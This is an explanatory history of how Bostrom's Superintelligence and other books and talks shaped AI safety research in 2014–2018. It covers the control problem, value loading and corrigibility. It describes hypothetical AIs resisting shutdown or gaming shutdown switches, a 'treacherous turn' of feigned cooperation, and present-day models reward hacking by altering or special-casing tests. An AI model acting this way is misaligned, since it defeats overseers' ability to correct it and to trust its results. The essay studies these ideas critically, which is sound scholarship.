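# How popular books and talks shaped the research agenda of AI safety, 2014–2018

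## AI safety before 2014, and how a book can change what researchers study

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or by pursuing goals people did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system do what the people it should serve intend. The field now has university centres and teams inside the big AI companies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of about 620 people working full time on its technical side. In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of two institutes that together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and together they spent perhaps $6.6 million.

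Over the same years, a handful of trade books and filmed talks brought the dangers of AI to a mass audience. Whether the books created the field depends on how they affected its research agenda, the set of problems that people in the field consider worth papers, posts and money, often written down as a list. Judging that effect requires knowing what the field already had before the books came out.

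### Two small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that the institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself. Later it turned to the dangers of such systems and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's own research. Its staff left most of their technical work from 2005 to 2007 unpublished, partly because they feared speeding up AI. In March 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. *Timeline of AI safety* also notes the close ties between the organisations of this period and transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, which probably did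 not help their standing in computer science departments.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, and that they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book in 2009 on risks to humanity's survival and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind was among the speakers. It hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and in September 2013 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another conference that FHI hosted. The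 most famous book of the period therefore grew out of the research community whose agenda it later seemed to set, and some influential readers had been in contact with that community for a year or more before the book went on sale.

The figure of two institutes depends on what counts as AI safety work. AI Impacts included only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from machine superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. This excluded engineers who worked on verifying and controlling software for other reasons. It also excluded the philosophers and computer scientists in machine ethics, who had written for years about moral behaviour in less powerful machines and had little contact with either institute.

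### What they had already argued

The oldest argument came from I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

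The weak point of the argument is that Good's definition does not settle how much each generation of machines would improve on the last. If every generation is 10 per cent better, fifty generations give an improvement of more than a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the issue with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected a slower and more gradual change.

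Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in that claim should read "extinction".

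Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats safety as a design problem. It uses the term "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that benefit people and do not harm them. It rules out any solution that works only while the machine has limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a solution fails once the machine improves. It also assumes, as a precaution, that nobody can restrain the machine by force. Safety therefore depends on getting the machine's goals right. Yudkowsky discusses a sceptic's example in which an AI, told to solve the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), turns the solar system into computing equipment and kills everyone in the process. He replies that the sceptic and the audience both immediately recognise this as unfriendly, and that a machine that fully understood how people make such judgements might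 need no compromise in its design. How to build that understanding into a machine remained unsolved.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the most technical of the early arguments. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change. The argument needs two ideas that recur throughout the subject. An agent is a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal. A utility function is a way of writing the goal down: it gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to can weigh each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results:

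expected utility of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Omohundro's own example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, is a chess robot that resists being unplugged. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on, and it would win 1,000 more if nobody stopped it. Giving way scores 0, while resisting with a one per cent chance of success scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The robot therefore resists, although its utility includes no term for fear or a wish to live. If 20 were subtracted from the utility whenever the robot resisted, resisting would score −10 and the robot would give way. Omohundro allowed for this by defining drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

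Omohundro's reason for expecting a machine to have a utility function was a theorem from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for one move after another and end up where it began, with less money. The theorem states that any agent which cannot lose resources pointlessly in this way must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Burden et al. object that human beings are often irrational and do not obviously maximise anything, so general intelligence does not require maximising utility. The theorem also does not specify what the utility function contains, so it does not show that a machine would take other people's resources.

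### Rewards and training

Omohundro said his argument applied whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. That generality was a strength in a philosophical argument, but it gave less help to someone with a working system, because the systems that began to succeed after 2012 contain no utility function written by a programmer.

In machine learning, a programmer sets up a model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and lets a procedure find good values for them, rather than writing the rules directly as in conventional software. To teach a neural network to recognise cats, the procedure feeds it a photograph, compares its answer with the correct label, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over a large collection of examples, the training data. The programmer chooses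 the data and the loss, but the rule for telling a cat from a dog ends up spread across the weights, where it is hard to read.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training closest to Omohundro's picture. The system acts, for instance in a video game, and receives a number called a reward after each step. Training changes the weights so that the system collects as much reward as possible over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

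Utility, as Omohundro used the term, describes what happens in the world, while a reward is a signal that a program computes from whatever it can measure. He gave an example of what can go wrong in the same talk. If the chess robot records its wins in an internal counter and its goal is to make that counter as large as possible, it can simply increase the counter without playing chess. Researchers later used the term reward hacking for this kind of failure, in which a system scores well on the measure it is trained on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Omohundro's remedy was to define the utility in terms of what one actually wants to happen. That is difficult with a trained system, since the designer can reward only what a sensor, a program or a human judge reports.

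Little of the work before 2014 addressed training in this practical sense. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's 2014 technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

### The books and talks

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence*, and covered many of the same topics for a general audience, with Good's life story and interviews with Yudkowsky and others. Seth Baum, who directed a small institute on catastrophic risk and whom Barrat cites in the book, praised it in a review. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also reviewed it, doubted that existing AI had anything like Omohundro's drives but thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Signs that the book affected research are harder to find. AI Impacts dates the field's growth from *Superintelligence*, and GiveWell's *Potential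 risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early review by a charity evaluator, referred readers to Bostrom's book and the responses to it. This evidence is weak, because the effects of two books published so close together are hard to separate and people tend to credit the more famous one. Barrat's book is still a useful comparison, because he made similar arguments at nearly the same time without an institute behind him.

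The main works that followed were these:

- January 2014: *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, on digital technology, growth and jobs.
- July 2014: *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, on how machines might surpass people and why controlling them would be hard.
- March 2015: Bostrom's TED talk, a short version of the book's case.
- May 2015: *Rise of the Robots*, by Martin Ford, a warning of mass unemployment.
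- June 2016: a TED talk by Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, on losing control of AI.
- September 2016: *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by Cathy O'Neil, on harm from scoring algorithms already in use.
- April 2017: Stuart Russell's TED talk, with three principles for safer AI.
- August 2017: *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, on possible long-term futures with AI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) is a research paper, but it belongs beside the popular books and talks because it restated the agenda for people who train neural networks.

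### How a book reaches an agenda

Scientists seldom learn their profession from popular books. In *Why should we care about science books?*, Lewenstein (2007) asks why anyone should look at books when new research appears in preprints and online journals. Part of an answer is that books can contribute to what Sandberg calls field-building, which involves persuading other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, drawing up agendas, setting up organisations and directing money towards them. A popular book can do the persuading, but the other tasks require other people, whom it can reach by three routes.

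A popular book or talk can change what researchers study in three ways. First, it can give a worry a name that shapes the work. Researchers may try to design a benevolent mind if the name is "friendly AI", or to restrain a dangerous one if it is "control". This influence is fairly easy to trace because the words turn up in later papers and calls for proposals. Second, a wealthy reader may fund a grant programme or start a laboratory, and the recipients study what the money is for. Grants have dates and amounts, though a donor may have had reasons besides the book. Third, a student or established researcher may read a book or watch a talk and change subject. This may matter most, but it is the hardest to document because the evidence is largely what people remember years afterwards.

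A popular book or talk can reach researchers without giving them something they can work on. To do that, its claims must be technically precise, which three tests can check. First, a claim should keep its conditions. "AI will resist being switched off" drops Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted", much as quotations of Good drop his proviso about docility. Second, a claim should define its terms. Good defines "ultraintelligent machine", but he gives no scale for "better" in "better machines", and the intelligence explosion depends on one. Third, somebody should be able to turn the claim into a problem to solve or test. The chess robot passes because anyone can write down its utility function and work out what it would do. "Make the machine friendly" does not pass until someone says what would count as success.

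The main rival explanation is progress in deep learning, which may have influenced even the researchers a book did reach. From 2012 neural networks improved quickly at recognising images, and within a few years they played Atari games at a human level and beat a champion at Go. A researcher who saw this might have started to worry without reading any of the books. Burden et al. credit both the attention from *Superintelligence* and the deep learning revolution with drawing in talent and funding, which leaves open how much each contributed. A third possibility is that the older AI safety community would have grown anyway.

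Dates can help separate the influence of the books from other causes. Interest from before July 2014 cannot be due to the published version of *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy, later one of the field's largest funders, lists a post on the Singularity Institute from 2012, a meeting with MIRI in 2013 and a conversation with the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell in February 2014. This test is slightly weaker because FHI circulated a draft in 2011. The content of the research agendas is better evidence. If deep learning drove the change, the new problems should be ones that appear when people train systems, such as reward hacking. If the books drove it, problems specific to superintelligence should attract papers and money even where no existing system could display them. What donors and recruits said at the time is better evidence than what they said after *Superintelligence*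 became famous. Where a book and a technical result came far enough apart, it would also help to know which one the money and people followed.

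## Superintelligence (2014): the control problem and value loading

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the control problem, the problem of keeping a system much more capable than people from acting against their interests. Bostrom argues that people must solve it before such a system exists, because they would probably not get a second attempt. He combines forecasts about how AI will develop with claims about which kinds of artificial mind are possible. The two need different evidence, but people who retell the book often do not distinguish them.

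### Takeoff and the lead it would give

The argument begins with speed. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less. He models its pace as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

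If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. The ratio makes the gap in I. J. Good's argument easier to see but does not fill it, because nobody has measured recalcitrance.

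Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the book, that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number that can grow almost without limit. Davis added that a machine that runs ten times faster only saves time, because a slower one can do the same work if people wait ten times as long. MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom had offered his equations "for illustration only", and that saving time is what makes such a machine dangerous. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI conceded that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator would have to wait for the accelerator to be built.

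In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, Brundage (2015) collected other doubts. Robin Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for a single project to race ahead of everyone else. Katja Grace, who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might block progress in AI. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that the matter deserved research now, though he had not settled it.

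Speed matters to Bostrom because a project that improves fast enough may gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. MIRI ran an online reading group when the book came out in the United States, and in the comments under its post *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher, questioned the size of the lead. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed that a very rapid and unexpected jump could give one group control, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one. Grace added that before the crossover most improvements come from the rest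 of the world, which is therefore probably improving nearly as fast. The forecast of a single dominant system therefore depends on the forecast of a fast takeoff.

### What such a system would do

Power alone does not make a system harmful. To predict what a powerful system would do, Bostrom uses two theses he had already published in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a sufficiently rational being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Parfit describes a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. Similarly,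 an AI could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts. This answer works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent system could have, not how likely each goal is. It has some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) explains "orthogonal to" as "at variance with", which turns a claim that goals and intelligence are independent into a claim that the machine's goals would oppose ours.

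Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for Steve Omohundro's idea that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom also lists better technology. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that most people file their tax returns but nobody says they have a drive to do so.

Here too Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent that can get good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent might change its goals to make a promise that others can trust. An agent whose rivals are equally strong may lose more than it gains by seizing resources. His most alarming version, in which a machine collects resources without limit, concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and whose technology lets it expand using very few resources. This version therefore assumes the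 decisive advantage that the earlier forecasts were meant to establish.

Bostrom thinks disaster is likely, not just possible, partly because it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with humane values. If so, developers who do not take special care will tend to build a machine without humane values. Such a machine has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people could otherwise switch it off, but it loses that reason once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety, so he wants the control problem solved before anyone builds the machine.

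| Premise | What it claims | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff | The step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take years at most | Forecast |
| Decisive advantage | One project may then gain enough of a lead to dominate the world | Forecast, dependent on a fast takeoff |
| Orthogonality | High intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Possibility |
| Instrumental convergence | Most goals give an agent reasons to survive and acquire resources | Prediction with exceptions |
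| Ease of simple goals | Developers can build a machine with a trivial goal more easily than one with humane values | Forecast about engineering |

### One million paperclips

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal would not make an AI stop. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop would, if it reasons well, never assign a probability of exactly zero to having failed, so it would always have something left to do.

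As a made-up example, suppose the outcome is worth 1 if there are exactly one million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. The AI has finished the job and thinks there is a one in a million chance that it made a mistake. Each recount catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes, which the AI then corrects.

| Recounts | Chance of a remaining mistake | Expected utility | Gain from the latest recount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
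| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.999999 | |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.99999999 | 0.00000009 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.999999999 | 0.000000009 |

Each recount adds a tenth as much as the one before, but always more than zero, and together the recounts add at most one millionth. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility will still do a hundredth recount rather than stop, if it has nothing better to do. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and better instruments, because they make the checks more reliable. Bostrom calls this outcome infrastructure profusion.

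The result holds only if the checks themselves don't reduce utility. Suppose the utility function subtracts one billionth for every recount. The third recount gains nine billionths, so the agent makes it. The fourth would gain only nine tenths of a billionth, less than the penalty, so the agent stops after three. A small risk of damaging a paperclip during each recount would also make it stop.

Bostrom stated this condition himself in 2012, when he used the example of 32 paperclips and wrote that the agent could keep checking if there were "no relevant cost" in doing so. The book makes a similar exception for an AI with a motivation system "of a special kind", or one whose goal penalises strategies with very wide effects on the world (quoted in the blog Productivity Readers' chapter notes, *Superintelligence*, 2020). Davis's summary omits this exception, and has the AI make its million paperclips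 and then exhaust the resources of the universe on checking the count. The omission matters because the exception contains the research problem of how to write down a penalty for wide effects that a clever system cannot get around.

Readers soon proposed other ways to make an agent stop. *Superintelligence 12*, the reading group's post on this chapter, mentions short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Some commenters preferred an agent that accepts any result good enough to pass a threshold. With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, the agent in the example would stop before its first recount. But the threshold does not make the agent safe, because a plan that covers the planet in counting machines also passes it. The designers would still need a rule for choosing among the plans that pass.

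All of this assumes that the AI maximises expected utility. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that people do not try to stop their own values from changing, partly because they are not well described as utility maximisers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 20*, another post from the reading group, someone asked why an AI would fit that description so much better. Neither Omohundro's theorem, for the reasons given earlier, nor machine learning answers this question. Training aims at a high reward or a low loss, as Burden et al. observe, but the trained system may have only habits that earned reward in the past, with no lasting goal that it would pursue everywhere. The paperclip calculation is correct for the agent it defines, but it does not establish that people will build such an agent.

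### Limiting what a system can do, or choosing its goals

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do.

Capability control includes confining the system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as typed answers. Designers could also limit its speed, memory or access to information, give it incentives to cooperate, or install tripwires, which are automatic tests that shut the system down when they detect something dangerous. Bostrom considers these measures temporary, because a system that people must restrain forever is of little use and a superintelligence may find a way around the barriers. He argues that designers will eventually have to choose the system's motives.

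*Superintelligence* describes four ways to give a system acceptable motives. The designers can write the values down directly, as Isaac Asimov did with his fictional laws of robotics. They can give the system a modest goal that limits its interests, such as answering questions. They can start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a digital copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. Or they can use indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for finding the right values and leaving the system to carry it out.

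Choosing good values still leaves the problem of getting them into the machine, which Bostrom calls value loading in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a function that gives each possible world a number according to how much happiness it contains. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or potential, does not help, because the definition must ultimately be expressed in mathematical operations and the contents of memory.

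The book goes through these methods:

- Explicit representation: programmers write the values in code.
- Evolutionary selection: a search process generates many agents and keeps those that behave well.
- Reinforcement learning: the system receives rewards for behaviour that people approve of.
- Value accretion: the system picks up values from experience, roughly as children do.
- Motivational scaffolding: the system starts with simple temporary goals, and its designers replace them once it has the concepts to represent better ones.
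- Value learning: the system works out from evidence which values it should pursue.
- Emulation modulation: designers adjust the motives of a digital brain, for instance with the digital equivalent of a drug.
- Institution design: many agents check one another, as people do in an organisation.

Value learning gets the most attention. Bostrom compares it to giving an agent the goal of realising whatever values someone has written on a piece of paper inside a sealed envelope. The agent does not know what the paper says, but it can look for evidence. Its decision rule, which the philosopher Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011, extends the formula for expected utility:

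value of action a = sum over worlds w of P(w given a) × [sum over utility functions U of P(U is the right one given w) × U(w)]

The inner sum averages over everything people might want, weighting each possibility by its probability. An agent using this formula has a reason to find out what people want before it does anything drastic. The designers no longer have to write down the right U, but they still face the difficulty of saying what makes a utility function "the right one" and what counts as evidence for it. If the agent can alter the evidence, it may do that instead of finding out what people want.

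The best-known form of indirect normativity is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever those wishes agree. Burden et al. point out that the proposal does not specify how much agreement is enough. Davis disliked the whole idea, and would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

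### Old problems under new names

Many of these ideas were familiar to readers of the earlier literature. The intelligence explosion comes from Good, convergent instrumental goals from Omohundro, value learning from Dewey, and coherent extrapolated volition from Yudkowsky. Even the phrase "value-loading problem" appears in Bostrom's 2012 paper, in a footnote citing Dewey and Yudkowsky.

Bostrom's most visible contribution was vocabulary. Besides the control problem, value loading and the treacherous turn, he named perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves its literal goal in a way nobody wanted. An AI with the goal of making people smile might act directly on their facial muscles. He also set each proposal against its strongest known objection. Brundage found *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more complete than earlier treatments, which he wrote had mostly been conference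 papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books such as James Barrat's. The New Yorker's 2015 profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credited the book with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to an untidy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. The book mainly added respectability to the existing ideas of an intelligence explosion and the danger of resource-seeking machines, because an Oxford professor had set them out at length for a university press.

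MIRI's research plan of late 2014 came out of the same small community as *Superintelligence*, but the specialists' priorities differed considerably from the book's. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, choosing the right objectives, and making the system tolerant of its designers' mistakes. MIRI thought that most of the questions researchers could already work on belonged to the first challenge. One was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute, and another was how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Value loading, the central problem of the book's later chapters, takes up a much smaller part of the agenda. MIRI had held workshops on several of the agenda's questions in 2013, so the book cannot have been their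 source.

### The off switch

Davis thought it would not be very hard to stop a dangerous machine, because its builders could hide a device inside it that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when signaled. MIRI replied that such switches would also need a solution to corrigibility, its term for a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI and FHI turned the problem of shutting down an AI agent into a mathematical one. According to Burden et al.'s summary of their result, the agent has a reason to misbehave whatever fixed value its designers assign to a shutdown. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent. If a shutdown is worth 0, the agent will try to prevent one. If a shutdown is worth 20, it will try to provoke one, perhaps by frightening its operators. Even at exactly 10, where the agent seems indifferent, a shutdown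 switch gives it a reason to gamble. Suppose a risky plan yields 20 half the time and 0 half the time. Without the switch, this plan is worth 10, the same as the safe one. With the switch, the agent can get itself shut down whenever the gamble goes badly and receive 10 instead of 0. The plan is then worth (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15, so the agent takes the risk.

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI treated the switch as a machine learning problem in "Safely interruptible agents" (2016). They considered a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person stops the robot and takes it inside. These interruptions make outdoor work seem less rewarding than it is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even in good weather, or to avoid being interrupted. The outcome depends on the learning rule. With Q-learning,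 a standard method, the robot judges a step by the best action that could follow it. An interruption does not change which action is best, so the robot can still learn the right behaviour. With a related method called Sarsa, the robot judges a step by the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to alter Sarsa to remove the distortion.

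These papers are more technically precise than anything the book offers on shutdown, since each defines an agent and a type of failure and then proves something about them. The paper on interruptions also describes the kind of agent that laboratories were already training. *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research, presents that paper as a result of FHI's collaboration with DeepMind and quotes Orseau calling it one of the first steps in AI safety research. Bostrom gave a talk at Google DeepMind in September 2014, shortly after the book came out. But the two organisations had been in contact since at least 2011, so it is hard to say that the book led to the collaboration.

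### Who read it

According to a University of Oxford case study, *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies by 2020 and was available in 31 languages. Universities write such case studies to show the influence of their research, so the figures need careful reading. Oxford also claims that the book reached more than 7 million people, but that number matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on two websites, and nobody knows how many of those viewers read the book.

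The book's most famous readers were in the technology industry. Elon Musk wrote in August 2014: "Worth reading Superintelligence. We need to be super careful with AI." Bill Gates recommended it in a March 2015 interview. These endorsements helped spread the book's vocabulary, and donors soon funded the subject too. Brundage complained in 2015 that newspapers were full of articles that tried to refute Bostrom, Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited existing AI was. Bostrom had never denied those limits. He argued that work on the control problem might take decades and should therefore start early.

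There is limited evidence that the book drew people into the field. The university quotes a reader who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem, but does not record whether the reader did so. Brundage finished the review while studying the governance of innovation at Arizona State University, and joined FHI in July 2016. The book may have influenced that move, but Brundage already had an academic interest in AI and responsible innovation and might have ended up at FHI anyway.

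### Knowing human values and acting on them

Davis's most interesting objection concerned value loading. He thought understanding ethics as people understand it was "one of the easier problems facing AI". An AI that could manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, would have to know what they consider moral. Davis could not see why it would then be hard to get the AI to follow the same morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whose biographies the AI would have read, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

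MIRI answered that a machine, like a person, could understand someone's motives without coming to share them. It added that progress would be harder to check in ethics than in computer vision, because people disagree about which moral answers are correct, whereas anyone can see whether a program has recognised a cat. If the designers asked the AI itself how to make it trustworthy, they would already need to know that its answer was honest.

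Bostrom had made the same distinction in the book, between knowing human values and acting on them. To the objection that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, he replied that it may well know and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. But he expected an early system to be too simple to represent a concept like happiness, and he thought that by the time it understood the concept, it might be powerful enough to resist any change to its goals.

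The language models of 2025 and 2026 have not followed that order. They learn what people mean by happiness, harm or a favour from human writing, without anyone having to define happiness in terms of memory addresses, and while their developers can still retrain them. On this point Davis was closer to the truth than Bostrom. The premise that trivial goals are easier to build than humane ones is also much weaker now, because developers train a model on text and then reward the answers they prefer, rather than writing a final goal in code.

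Davis's next step has fared worse. Models that follow complicated instructions well can also learn to exploit the way they are graded. Given a programming task and a set of automatic tests, a model may alter the tests, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. When asked, the same model can often explain that the user wanted a program that works. It learned the shortcut anyway because its training rewarded passing the tests. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles Bostrom's perverse instantiation on a small scale.

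Cheating on tests is weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's argument. A model that cheats on some tests may behave well on others, and its developers can often reduce the cheating with better tests and more training. A machine that pursued one fixed goal everywhere and resisted changes to it would be much harder to correct. Developers can now shape a system that already understands them and cannot yet stop them, a chance Bostrom feared they would miss. But they still have to test whether the training worked, and a model that has learned to satisfy its graders may pass that test even if the training failed.

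## Superintelligence, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

Bostrom's book soon reached people who could fund research or start a laboratory. Two such groups, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, left detailed evidence of their thinking. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation that GiveWell created with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. OpenAI, now the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs.

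### Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later ran Open Philanthropy, first heard MIRI's arguments seven years before *Superintelligence* came out. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not consider MIRI a good place to donate.

Karnofsky explained why in a long 2012 post, arguing that the institute's plan was dangerous even by its own standards. He imagined that the institute had built an immensely powerful AI and believed it had proved the AI's goal safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because there might be a mistake in the proof, the definition of safety or the AI's model of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

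His other main objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program like this:

- Tool: work out which action A scores highest on measure P, given data D, then show the user A and the reasoning behind it.
- Agent: work out which action A scores highest on measure P, given data D, then carry out A.

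A tool and an agent differ only in the last step, so programmers could leave out the instruction to act. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, and Karnofsky expected the same of very capable AI. This challenged Omohundro's argument and later Bostrom's, which both assume a machine that acts to maximise something. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had either deserved the complaints or failed to answer them clearly in writing.

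Some of the institute's supporters replied that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that programmers that reckless would not use the institute's safety theory either. The blogger Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a different problem, that a system can affect the world through its answers alone, without being instructed to act. For example, a route planner trained to predict journey times accurately might learn to send drivers down slow roads with steady traffic, because those journeys are easier to predict.

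Karnofsky also doubted the institute's arguments because he felt unqualified to judge them and hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He inferred that computer scientists had a strong counterargument they were not bothering to state. His best guess was that it concerned the distinction between tools and agents.

### Why the book's reception mattered more than its arguments

Karnofsky's views had begun to change before the book came out, as he recounts in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of the risks, interviewing researchers including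 Stuart Russell over the next few months. In June, the month before publication, Karnofsky wrote that the lack of activity on these risks probably had no good justification, and that if so he hoped to make the cause a priority.

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* by then. He thought its message was "very similar" to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Friends in machine learning told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents. He counts this reception as the most dramatic influence on his view of why experts had been silent.

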